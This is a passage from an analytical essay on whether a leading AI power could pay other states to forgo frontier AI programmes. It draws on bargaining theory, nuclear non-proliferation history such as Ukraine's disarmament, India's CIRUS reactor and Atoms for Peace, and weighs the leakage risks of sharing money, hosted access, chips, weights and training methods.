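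Both sides lose by this. If the leader could secure only 500 while the other state kept its programme, there would be 160 left over to share once each side had as much as it could get alone. Powell's condition for a breakdown compares this surplus with the shift in power:

*δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]*

Here B is the total to divide, M₁ and M₂ are what the leader and the other state can each secure on their own, t is the present period, and δ converts later benefits into today's value. The left side is the leader's gain in strength from one period to the next, which is 700 minus 500, or 200, in the example. The right side is the surplus of 160. Because the gain is larger than the surplus, no promise the leader would keep is enough. A smaller or slower shift would leave room for a deal.

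*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) examines a case closer to an AI agreement, because the concession itself causes the shift in power. Two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and today's division determines each side's odds of winning a war tomorrow. Fearon found that although each concession invites the next, the conceding state does not fight as long as those odds change smoothly with territory. The stronger side can always find a demand small enough that the other prefers to give way. War becomes possible where the odds jump, for example when one state gets control of the far side of a mountain range. Powell later showed that the jump may have to be fairly large. If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, the chance of winning has to jump by about 11 percentage points.

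Fearon's result seems to favour agreements in which a state gives up its programme in small steps and receives something for each. But when a little more territory greatly improves the odds of winning a war, the weaker side gradually loses nearly everything without any fighting. If a small lead in AI makes further progress much faster, a gradual agreement could likewise hold at every step and still leave the abstaining state with very little.

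Spaniel is more optimistic about payments. In his model they continue because the receiving state would go back to building if they stopped, which would leave the paying state worse off than continuing to pay. This requires the receiving state to keep a programme worth restarting. A government can return to a shelved nuclear weapon design after ten years and the design will still work, but a frontier model shelved for even two years will have fallen behind the frontier.

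Using the earlier numbers, suppose that after three years without a programme the state's chance of success has fallen from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. Restarting would now bring an expected loss of 10, so the leader could stop paying without prompting a new programme. If the state expects only three instalments of 50, and the arrangement has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each of those years, the offer is worth about 136, far less than the 340 the state gave up.

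As one remedy, *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt its programme under an agreement without fully dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. But the more easily China could restart, the less the United States would gain from the deal. The two sides could also negotiate over the shift in power by having the leader slow down as well. Plan A's shared ceiling does this, but the United States would give up the lead that many American advocates want to protect.

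Neither remedy may be enough if AI becomes extremely powerful. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that a leader with new weapons, enormous wealth or immunity to nuclear attack could abandon nearly all its commitments with few consequences. Other governments might refuse every deal because they expected this, even if it never happened.

### Security, standing and neighbours

The acceptance condition represents everything a government cares about as one number for the prize. Some of these things have little to do with income, and the leader cannot easily match them with money.

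Security is probably the largest part of what an offer must cover. A government may want frontier AI because it fears what a hostile neighbour would do with it. Protection against the neighbour, or a promise that the neighbour will also abstain, might ease that fear, but cheap access to a medical model would not.

Whether a neighbour also stops can greatly change the price. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 units in the prize come from not falling behind a rival next door. If the rival also agrees to stop, and the first state believes it, the prize falls to 400. For a state with a 40 per cent chance of winning it, the programme is then worth 100 instead of 340. The leader may therefore pay less to two rivals together than it would have paid to one of them alone. A state that sees its neighbour refuse will want more.

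It is harder to work out how much to offer governments that want prestige. Some want to belong to the small group that can build the strongest systems, and an offer of subsidised access confirms that they do not. A place in a joint project to build a frontier model might come closer to what they want. The desire for prestige can also work in the leader's favour, because a government can gain standing by publicly renouncing something.

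The condition also treats a sure 340 and an uncertain 340 as equal. Finance ministers often prefer the sure sum, which would help the leader. But ten yearly instalments may outlast several governments on each side, and a head of government who cancels a popular programme suffers the political damage at once, while successors collect most of the money.

### What a state gets by refusing

The outside option considered so far is a state's own AI programme. A state that refuses the offer can also use AI that others provide, so it may get part of what the leader offers anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and a state can run them whether or not it accepts the offer.

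Suppose that hosted access to the leader's best model is worth 50 a year to a state, and that an open-weight model some months behind is worth 35. The leader's offer then adds only 15 a year. Over ten years, with a 95 per cent chance each year that the offer survives, that is worth about 114, which is not enough for a state whose programme is worth 340. If the state could buy the same hosted access on the market, the offer would be worth no more than the price it saves. Guarantees of reactor fuel faced a similar difficulty, since states could already buy fuel commercially.

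The leader could improve its offer by providing models that are far ahead of anything on the market, but those are the models it has most reason to keep to itself. It could also try to make refusing less attractive by restricting what its own companies publish, but developers in other countries could still publish their models.

Some of these alternatives come from rival governments. Semafor, citing CNBC, reported in mid-2026 that China's top diplomat had said Beijing was "accelerating the establishment of a global AI cooperation organization". O'Keefe thinks Chinese aid may come with fewer conditions than American aid, and the new organisation may well not require its members to give anything up.

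Suppose this organisation offered benefits worth 30 a year without conditions. If a state could accept both offers, the Chinese offer would not change what the United States had to pay. But the United States might insist that the state choose, perhaps because it did not want its models to run beside Chinese equipment. It would then be paying for exclusivity as well as restraint, and its yearly instalment would rise by the lost 30, from about 45 to about 75.

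The nuclear trade had this problem too. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* argues that unless suppliers act as a cartel, having more of them increases competition and lets buyers play them off against each other. The resulting transfers help states acquire nuclear weapons or come within reach of them. In its account, there are nine nuclear-armed states rather than the twenty-five or more that some analysts predicted because of how the market developed and how far the great powers managed to limit transfers. The United States and China now compete to supply AI and have no comparable understanding about what to withhold.

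### Ukraine in 1994

Ukraine is the best-known case of a state that gave up nuclear arms for compensation. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was on Ukrainian territory. Ukraine and Russia negotiated over the weapons, and the United States joined after the talks seemed to break down in September 1993. According to *The Trilateral Process*, Pifer's history of the negotiations, the three presidents signed terms in January 1994 under which Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for elimination. In return, Ukraine would receive compensation for the highly enriched uranium in them, American help in dismantling missiles, silos and bombers, and security assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain.

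Russia paid for the uranium in kind. According to Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, it agreed to supply fuel rods for Ukrainian reactors, containing low-enriched uranium equivalent to what came out of the warheads. According to Middle East Transparent, the presidents set 1 June 1996 in confidential letters as the deadline for the last warhead to leave, and Moscow promised compensation for the non-strategic warheads Ukraine had already handed over. In February 1994, Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed on delivery schedules and on a debt write-off as part of the payment.

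By the standard of the acceptance condition, Ukraine was in a weak bargaining position. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) describes the warheads as deteriorating, so they were losing value and would have cost more to keep usable. In exchange for them, Ukraine got fuel, relief from its oil and gas debts and international standing. It was also under heavy pressure. In April 1993 President Kravchuk complained to his Georgian counterpart that Moscow and Washington were together "twisting my arms painfully", according to The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*. The payment made it easier for him to accept what both powers were already demanding.

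Brookings found that the parties carried out the material part of the bargain fairly smoothly. Each delivery took place within a few years, and for much of that time Ukraine still had warheads it could have withheld. Russia therefore had a reason to keep delivering fuel, as Spaniel's model would predict.

The security assurances had no such support. The Budapest Memorandum set them out in December 1994, and by mid-1996 Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold. According to Polskie Radio (2025), Russia broke the assurances twice, by annexing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022, and the other signatories did too little to stop it. Russia's promise lasted about twenty years. A promise with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting that long.

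The National Interest argues that defending Ukraine's territory was never a serious option in 1993, so even a government that foresaw the danger might not have obtained a firmer commitment. CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024) notes that, after ten years of war, many Ukrainians nonetheless question the decision to disarm. Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* (2025) takes its title from a remark by Ukraine's foreign minister on the memorandum's anniversary. Any government offered AI benefits plus security promises will know this history.

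Two differences limit the comparison with AI. Ukraine gave up finished weapons it had inherited, whereas a laggard state would give up a programme that might never succeed. Inspectors could also count Ukraine's warheads as they left the country, which made it easy to match each shipment with a payment. An AI agreement could still copy the Ukrainian schedule by spreading the state's concessions over the whole life of the payments, but a state that has promised not to train a model has nothing comparable to hand over each year.

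### South Korea in the 1970s

South Korea gave up a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s mainly because it risked losing support from its ally, the United States. President Park Chung-hee started the programme in secret after Richard Nixon told Asian allies to do more for their own defence and withdrew one of the two American infantry divisions in the country. Park's government arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant that could have supplied plutonium for weapons.

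American officials pressed both countries to cancel the sale. They warned Seoul that it was endangering American financing for its nuclear power stations and its security relationship with the United States. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and abandoned the French plant early in 1976, although some weapons research seems to have continued for several more years.

In terms of the acceptance condition, the United States mainly raised the cost of the programme rather than the value of its offer. If a state with a 40 per cent chance of success would lose an alliance worth 400 by going ahead, its costs rise from 60 to 460, and a programme that was worth 340 now loses 60. The leader need not pay anything new, but it has to keep supplying the protection. The other state also has to believe that the protection is real and that the leader would withdraw it if the programme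 went ahead. Nixon's troop withdrawal had weakened the first belief and helped to start the programme.

Historians disagree about what holds such an ally back. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of research on non-proliferation, Hal Brands accepts that security guarantees have restrained proliferation. But for front-line states such as South Korea and West Germany, he wonders how much of the restraint came from the guarantee and how much from the American soldiers who backed it. A promise is harder to abandon when soldiers are already in the country, which may be why it persuades governments that would discount a written one.

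Pressure of this kind works only on states that depend on the leader for something vital. It could influence Taiwan or South Korea, and perhaps Canada and the United Arab Emirates, if they ever built frontier programmes that worried Washington. It would not work on China, the country that matters most to American advocates of a deal, because China does not rely on American protection. The United States would have to offer China benefits or make much more dangerous threats.

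### Who gains when most states abstain

In both of these cases, one or two powerful states dealt with a single weaker one. For an offer to many states at once, we also need to explain why the willing ones join and what happens to the rest. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) does this for the nuclear case by combining two familiar views of the regime, as a grand bargain that benefits everyone who joins and as a cartel through which the nuclear powers keep others out.

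Coe and Vaynman find each view incomplete without the other. Some states would build weapons whatever the bargain offered, so widespread abstention requires the superpowers to work together to coerce them. But the superpowers do not have the means to coerce every state, so most must comply by choice. Coe and Vaynman document the superpowers colluding to negotiate and enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime has reduced proliferation substantially, contrary to earlier studies.

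Their theory implies an unequal distribution of gains. The superpowers gain most clearly, because early proliferation had disrupted their alliances. They also share the burden of enforcement, and by acting together each avoids being exploited by the other. The majority of states also gain, since they comply willingly. Much of their gain comes from the coercion of others. As Brands points out in his review of the article, states hold back more readily when they expect the great powers to restrain their peers too. A minority of states lose, because they give up weapons they would have preferred to build.

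The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the same forum, thinks Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. In his view, the superpowers co-operated mainly because they had reached strategic parity and could each destroy the other, and because the Soviet Union was particularly anxious about a nuclear-armed West Germany. If he is right, their co-operation depended on conditions that may not hold between the United States and China over AI.

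An AI offer would cost less if the United States and China both held other states back, because each of those states could expect its neighbours to abstain, and many would accept a modest payment or none. If only the United States made the offer, it would have to pay states that feared their neighbours would go ahead, and any state it tried to coerce could turn to China for chips and models. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition between the great powers is already eroding the co-operation on which the nuclear regime rested. Among the AI proposals, only Plan A has the two powers enforcing a limit together.

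## What Atoms for Peace gave away

The reactor fuel that Russia sent Ukraine in return for its warheads contained too little uranium-235 to make new ones. Earlier nuclear aid was sometimes more dangerous. After Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, the United States and other suppliers gave reactors, materials and training to governments that had promised little in return. India used this aid to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion. Most other recipients built no weapons, and political scientists still disagree about how much the aid helped nuclear weapons spread.

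### Reactors, fuel and published chemistry

American policy had begun with secrecy, and a 1946 law kept most nuclear knowledge even from close allies. That year the United States also proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, one of which attributes the refusal to Soviet suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own weapons, so secrecy protected much less.

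Congress changed the law in 1954, and the United States then signed agreements with dozens of countries. Under the standard early agreement, it leased a country up to six kilograms of uranium-235, in fuel enriched to no more than 20 per cent, for a research reactor. Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments, medical isotopes and training, but no electricity. Washington offered to pay half the cost of the reactor, up to $350,000. It later supplied some countries with weapons-grade fuel, which allowed smaller and more powerful reactor cores. A new school at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, taught foreign engineers to design and run reactors. The Soviet Union supplied research reactors to its own allies and to friendly states such as Egypt.

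In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Scientists from the nuclear powers and France presented work that their governments had until then kept secret, and the conference produced more than a thousand papers. Some of them dealt with reprocessing. In the method that became standard, operators dissolve spent fuel in acid, use an organic solvent to separate the uranium and plutonium from most of the radioactive waste, and then separate the plutonium from the uranium. A country that had the papers still faced difficult engineering, because spent fuel is so radioactive that people have to handle it by remote control behind thick shielding, but it no longer needed to work out the chemistry for itself.

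Conditions varied by supplier. American agreements for research reactors required recipients to promise not to use the aid for weapons and gave American officials a right to inspect, while other suppliers sometimes required only the promise. No international inspectorate existed until the IAEA began work in 1957, and its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only reactors below 100 megawatts. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds it unclear whether the agency should give priority to promoting nuclear power or policing its use.

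### CIRUS and the test of 1974

The best-known case of a supplier relying on the promise alone is Canada's aid to India. In 1955 Canada offered India a large research reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid programme for Asia, and the two governments signed an agreement the next year. The reactor was modelled on one at Chalk River, Ontario, and could produce 40 megawatts of heat, far more than the small training reactors most countries received. The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water for it, and it was named CIRUS after Canada, India and the United States.

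The choice of heavy water largely determined how much influence the suppliers would have later. A reactor like CIRUS needs a material that slows neutrons down. Ordinary water does this, but it absorbs so many neutrons that the uranium has to be enriched. Heavy water absorbs far fewer, so CIRUS could run on natural uranium, which India mined and soon made into fuel itself. A supplier of enriched fuel can cancel the next delivery, but India had little left to buy from Canada or the United States to keep CIRUS running.

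Plutonium forms in any such reactor when uranium-238, which makes up most of natural uranium, absorbs neutrons. If the operators remove the fuel early, the plutonium is well suited to weapons. India's operators could do this whenever they liked, because no outside inspector counted the fuel rods. A reactor of this size can make enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year.

India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and the American contract restricted use of the heavy water in similar words. Neither document defined a peaceful purpose or set up regular inspections.

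CIRUS started up in July 1960. In 1964 India opened a reprocessing plant on the same site at Trombay, near Mumbai. Indian engineers based its design on the published chemistry, and an American company helped with the plans. By 1974 more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers had trained at American nuclear institutions. Everything India had acquired had a civilian use, and India said it wanted the plutonium for a later generation of power reactors.

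Both suppliers warned India before the test. In 1970 the United States told India that using CIRUS plutonium in any explosion, even one described as peaceful, would break the heavy water contract. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, sent a similar warning in 1971. India did not accept this reading, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the superpowers were studying the use of nuclear explosions for mining and excavation, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not signed, promised its members the benefits of such explosions. The plutonium came from CIRUS, not from Tarapur, the American-built power station whose imported fuel was under inspection.

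Canada froze its nuclear aid within days and ended it in 1976. India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010. Withdrawing aid could slow work on India's later power stations, but it could not recover the plutonium, the plant or the training.

The test also led the suppliers to co-ordinate. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union and France, met in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the guidelines they published in 1978, a buyer had to accept IAEA safeguards on what it bought and promise not to use it in any nuclear explosive, which ruled out India's reading of "peaceful". The suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. A buyer could still keep its other nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. The United States closed that gap for its own exports in 1978, and the group did the same in 1992.

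### Counting the weapons programmes

Political scientists have compared many countries over several decades to find out how often nuclear aid leads to weapons. Their results conflict, partly because they count different kinds of aid.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) looked at civilian nuclear co-operation in general, using agreements between pairs of states. Fuhrmann's data for *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* include more than 2,000 such agreements from 1950 to 2000. States that received more civilian help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. Fuhrmann found this even for aid that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and concluded that no form of nuclear aid is proliferation-proof.

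Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) covers a much narrower group of transfers, which he calls sensitive assistance, meaning enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. For example, China's help to Pakistan in the early 1980s included enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs. Kroenig found that states receiving such help were more likely to obtain nuclear weapons. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Brown and Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical co-operation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear aid. They found a higher risk of proliferation among states that the agency had helped with the fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing.

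*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) covers only power reactors. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, Miller recorded whether the country had a power reactor operating or under construction, and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. He also compared how often weapons programmes succeeded, how well American intelligence judged them, and how often the United States imposed sanctions on them. The table gives his main comparisons and shows the number of cases where there are few.

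| What Miller compared | With a nuclear energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating reactors | 0.17% (1 start in 592 country-years) | 0.25% (14 in 5,606) |
| The same, counting reactors under construction too | 0.51% (4 in 780) | 0.20% (11 in 5,418) |
| Weapons programmes that produced a weapon | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
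| Years of pursuing weapons in which the state faced American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

In the second row, the yearly chance is more than twice as high in countries with energy programmes, which seems to support the conventional view, but four starts are very few. When Miller removed Iran, whose power programme was dormant when its weapons programme began, the statistical support for a difference largely disappeared. Countries that build power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes weapons easier to build. Miller ran nine regressions, most with controls for factors such as industry, income and security threats. The estimated effect of an energy programme was negative in seven of them and statistically significant at the 95 per cent level in none. In the model most favourable to the conventional view, which had no such controls, the odds of starting a weapons programme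 were about 2.7 times as high in countries with energy programmes. Once he allowed for wealth and industry, the odds were only 40 per cent higher, while industrial capacity alone multiplied them by about seven.

Miller concedes that his tests have limited statistical power because such events are rare. With fifteen starts in the whole period, the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect. The same scarcity affects every study of this question, including those that found that aid does raise the risk. The success rates also depend heavily on how one case is classified. North Korea briefly had a power reactor under construction, and if Miller had counted that as an energy programme, 50 per cent of weapons programmes alongside power reactors would have succeeded, against about 29 per cent of the others.

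Miller's finding conflicts with Fuhrmann's less than it seems to. Miller left out research reactors, so a transfer like CIRUS does not count as an energy programme in his data. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Training, research reactors and help with the fuel cycle may well raise the risk while a working power programme does not.

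### Who gets the aid

Suppliers choose which states get reactors, and the way they choose could produce any of these results. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann himself found that suppliers favour their allies, states that share their enemies and, if the suppliers are democracies, other democracies. He reports a similar pattern in his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. A state that shares an enemy with its supplier probably faces threats in its region and has its own reasons to want a bomb.

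Suppose that 20 of 100 states face a serious threat, and that a quarter of them start a weapons programme whether or not they get aid. The other 80 never do. If suppliers help 16 of the threatened states and 24 of the others, four of the 40 recipients start a programme, compared with one of the 60 non-recipients. Aid would seem to multiply the risk by six, even though it had no effect.

The bias can also run the other way. Suppose a power reactor doubles a threatened state's chance of starting a weapons programme, from one in four to one in two, but cautious suppliers sell to only four threatened states and 36 safe ones. Two of the 40 buyers (5 per cent) would then start a programme, compared with four of the 60 other states (nearly 7 per cent), so the reactors would look harmless.

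Part of the gap Kroenig found between recipients and other states may reflect how determined the recipients were. A government that asks for a reprocessing plant or a bomb design may already have decided to build weapons, and its supplier may know this. The help could still make the difference between success and failure. Brown and Kaplow's result is open to much the same doubt, because a government that wants to keep the weapons option open has good reason to ask the IAEA for fuel-cycle projects. Politics also affects who gets the agency's help. States not aligned with the United States tend to receive more of it while they sit on the agency's board or after making nuclear concessions.

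Miller considers whether selection bias could favour his argument. He knows of only one country, Libya, where outside pressure prevented a power reactor altogether, and Libya was already seeking weapons. Countries with energy programmes were less open to trade and less likely to receive American aid, so they were not obviously easier to pressure. They were, however, more likely to have allies with nuclear weapons, which gives a state less reason to build its own. Miller controlled for these alliances but accepts that statistical controls cannot rule out selection bias.

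### Inspection and dependence

Many countries took the technology and never sought a weapon. Miller counts 28 that had power reactors built or under construction between 1945 and 2009 and did not pursue weapons. They include Japan, Finland and both Germanys, all in places where a government might have felt it needed a weapon. Denmark, Ghana, Greece, Indonesia and Peru had research reactors but never went on to nuclear power, and they do not appear among the states that sought weapons either.

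Miller attributes this to the attention and dependence that a power programme creates. Its reactors are easy to watch, intelligence agencies can gather information through its foreign suppliers, and inspectors usually have access. American intelligence seldom underestimated weapons programmes in countries with power reactors, though it often overestimated them. States that hid everything were better at avoiding detection at first. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. In 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme there and judged that a weapons capability would depend heavily on a foreign reactor.

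The reactors also need fuel, and few countries make it. In 2017 thirty-one countries operated nuclear power stations, but only twelve made fuel rods for light water reactors, by far the most common type. These reactors use ordinary water as a coolant and to slow neutrons, so they need enriched uranium. A government that imports its fuel therefore risks losing electricity if it starts a weapons programme.

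Sweden, like India, used American heavy water, but with a different result. The Swedish government had designed its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to supply plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s, military use of the reactors would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States, and officials saw no economic case for a civilian reprocessing plant before 1975. In 1963 they concluded that light water reactors with enriched fuel made more financial sense. The United States kept that fuel cheap to draw countries towards such reactors, and the fuel came with American inspections. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but its energy programme became one of the restraints.

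Taiwan started building power reactors shortly after it had begun a weapons programme. When the United States pressed it in 1977, most officials at one meeting thought Taiwan had to accept the American terms, because nuclear stations would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar pressure along with threats to its alliance, and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless Seoul agreed not to build a reprocessing plant. Miller says these are fairly easy cases, since both governments also relied on the United States for protection.

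A civilian nuclear programme can also create domestic opponents of nuclear weapons. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, officials in Japan's nuclear industry opposed even discussing a Japanese weapon, because it might damage their reprocessing plans. Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear co-operation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

None of this restrains a government that nobody is willing to punish. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all built weapons while running energy programmes. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders expected apartheid to keep their country under sanctions even if they ended the weapons programme. The restraint also depends on who the supplier is. By 2017 American companies had won only four of the sixty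 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the dominant exporter.

### Which aid leaked

Suppliers lost control of most of the aid that helped recipients towards weapons once it arrived. They could not take back training or published papers. India could run CIRUS on its own uranium, and its reprocessing plant worked without further help from abroad. Inspections could have reduced the danger from the reactor, but Canada had not required them. The statistical evidence is imperfect, and it is strongest for help with enrichment and reprocessing. It is weaker for training and research reactors, because selection could explain the correlations behind Fuhrmann's finding and most recipients never sought a bomb.

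Power reactors that ran on supplied fuel gave away much less weapons capability. They produce plutonium, and even light water reactors make some that a state could use in a weapon. But to extract it, the state needs a reprocessing plant, which is expensive and hard to justify for a small programme, and building one puts its fuel supply at risk. By one count, 21 countries have had enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of these had energy programmes. These countries could build a weapon faster than most, so the aid reduced the time they would need even where it did not lead to a bomb.

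An AI offer that included training for model developers would resemble the training Indian engineers received in America. Hosted access is closer to supplying fuel, though AI can leak in ways that fuel cannot.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. In their view, plutonium and enriched uranium met that condition, and AI has no equivalent. The nearest counterpart is advanced chips, but they doubt that controls on chips can hold for long against smuggling, Chinese production and better algorithms.

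This overstates how scarce the nuclear inputs were. Scott Kemp, a researcher whom Miller cites, showed that a country with modest technical skills could build centrifuges and enrich uranium by itself, and most countries that developed centrifuges alone did so undetected. If scarcity had been all that held states back, more of them would probably have the bomb. Monitoring and dependence also held states back, and a leader in AI could try to reproduce both. Monitoring may be harder for AI, though. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is digital and difficult to detect, and that private companies do much of the development.

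Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the value of nuclear weapons is all or nothing, because even an old, crude bomb transforms a state's position. The value of AI, by contrast, rises gradually with performance. A state that forgoes the frontier can still gain a great deal from models a little behind it, so the leader can offer something useful without sharing its best system. But every improvement in what the leader shares also strengthens the recipient somewhat, and no performance threshold separates a benefit from a strategic asset. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage.

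Some critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology would prefer to govern AI through standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications. Hatz thinks critics overlook much of the comparison's purpose. It can provide warnings as well as models to copy, and learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful too. The CIRUS case fits her argument, because a supplier that accepts an undefined promise and cannot check it runs much the same risk with chips or model weights as with a reactor.

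The hardest difference to get around is that AI has no equivalent of the weapons-grade threshold. Nuclear inspectors can tell power-station fuel from bomb material by measuring how far a sample has been enriched. The nuclear threshold is blurred in places, as reactor plutonium shows, but a state still has to build or misuse a particular kind of plant to cross it. AI developers use the same data centres and methods to train a model that answers nurses' questions and one that could help design a pathogen, and the two may be the same model.

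Hatz and her co-author suggest basing the limit on what a model can do. Under what they call if-then commitments, development continues unless tests reveal a dangerous capability that the parties agreed on beforehand. They admit that reliably verifying the safety of advanced AI is still very difficult. The tests also need a model to examine, so a state that stopped training when its model reached the agreed capability would already hold the weights. By contrast, inspectors who find uranium enriched to 20 per cent have some warning before anyone has a bomb.

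## Sharing AI without sharing the means to build it

Suppliers of reactor fuel can make a delivery safer by keeping its enrichment low. AI has no such threshold, so a leader that wants to share benefits has to control the risk mainly through the form in which it shares them. A country that runs a medical hotline for nurses could receive the same medical knowledge as a shipment of drugs, as answers from a model abroad, or as model weights. The drugs would do almost nothing to help it build its own model, but the weights would help a great deal. Such help can be called "leakage" when the supplier does not intend it.

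### From money to training methods

Sharing money reveals very little about how to build AI. The leader could pay governments or citizens directly, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends abroad, an option that Clare and colleagues describe. They point out that recipients may value cash more than help in kind because they can spend it on anything. Nobody can take back money that the recipient has spent, though the leader can stop the next payment and could freeze shares in its own companies. However, recipients could use the money to buy chips. In early 2025 Clare and colleagues cited a forecast that the compute for a single training run might cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. Paying $100 to each person in a country of ten million would add up to the same sum. Giving money is therefore safe only while the leader and its allies control who can buy chips in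 large numbers.

Finished products such as medicines, vaccines and weather forecasts reveal about as little of how to build AI, since nobody can train a model on a vaccine. A long run of forecasts might help a country train its own forecasting model, but hardly a general one. The recipient doesn't need chips or engineers to use these products. The supplier can stop deliveries, but a country that has the formula for a drug and a licence to make it can keep making it. The drawback is that the supplier decides which problems to work on. Clare and colleagues expect local developers to care more about regional diseases and local farming than foreign developers do.

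A narrow model, built for one purpose such as predicting the weather, lets the recipient produce its own results. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen prefers narrow models to general ones partly because they are easier to evaluate. The supplier can host a narrow model and keep the power to switch it off, or hand over the weights and lose that power. Either way, a model trained only on weather data is a poor starting point for a general one. However, many models sold for medicine or law are general models that a company has trained further and told to stay on topic. A recipient with the weights of such a model could probably undo much of the restriction. A narrow model can also be dangerous in its own field, most obviously in biology.

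With hosted access to a general model, the country could use one system for nursing, tax forms, school lessons and software. The subsidy could be worth a lot in poor countries. Clare and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Hosted access also needs a good internet connection, and in 2023 only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online. The provider can end the service immediately, or its government can order it to. The recipient can also use hosted access to build AI, by training another model on the answers or asking the hosted model for help with AI research.

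Compute restricted to inference gives the recipient more independence. It gets time on chips and can run a model of its choice, perhaps an open-weight one that it has adapted to a local language. Clare and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cloud service. On a platform service, the provider sets up the tools that the customer uses to build applications, so the provider can limit the customer to running finished models. On an infrastructure service, the customer works directly with the hardware and decides what to run. An inference-only restriction is therefore much easier to enforce on a platform service, though the provider can cut off access to either service.

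Unrestricted chips, which the recipient installs in its own data centre, can train models as well as run them. The leader cannot take them back, but it can refuse to sell replacements or make repairs, and the chips lose their value within years as faster ones appear. The recipient might also pass them on, so sending chips even to a harmless country carries a risk. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, a case that Anthropic cites as evidence of weak enforcement.

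Model weights are harder still to control, because the recipient can copy the file in minutes. The recipient can then run the model in private, remove its safeguards, study its design, and use it to generate as much training data as its chips allow. Nobody can revoke this access afterward. The weights do go out of date, since having them does not enable the recipient to build the next model.

Of the things a leader could share, training methods would do most to help a recipient build its own frontier AI. They include the code, the preparation of the data, the design of the model, and the experience of people who have run large training jobs. According to Clare and colleagues, companies rarely publish everything that another developer would need to repeat a training run. A leader could also teach foreign engineers, as Argonne did for reactors, but it could not take that knowledge back. The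 engineers may also leave the recipient state. Clare and colleagues report that in 2022 only about one in five AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there, so a training programme might supply engineers to the leader's own companies.

This order assumes a recipient that lacks everything, but how much a benefit helps a state build frontier AI depends on what the state already has. Chips are of limited use without engineers, as are methods without chips. China has excellent researchers but too few advanced chips, so chips may be the most dangerous thing the United States could give it, ahead of weights or methods. A country with plenty of chips but few experienced researchers would gain more from methods. A leading state also has to look at the whole package, because hosted access, a computing grant and a training programme might each be fairly safe but together add up to a national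 AI programme.

### Learning from the answers

Distillation lets a state with access to a strong model build its own by training on the strong model's answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original but costs much less to develop, because someone else has already paid to find out how to produce good answers.

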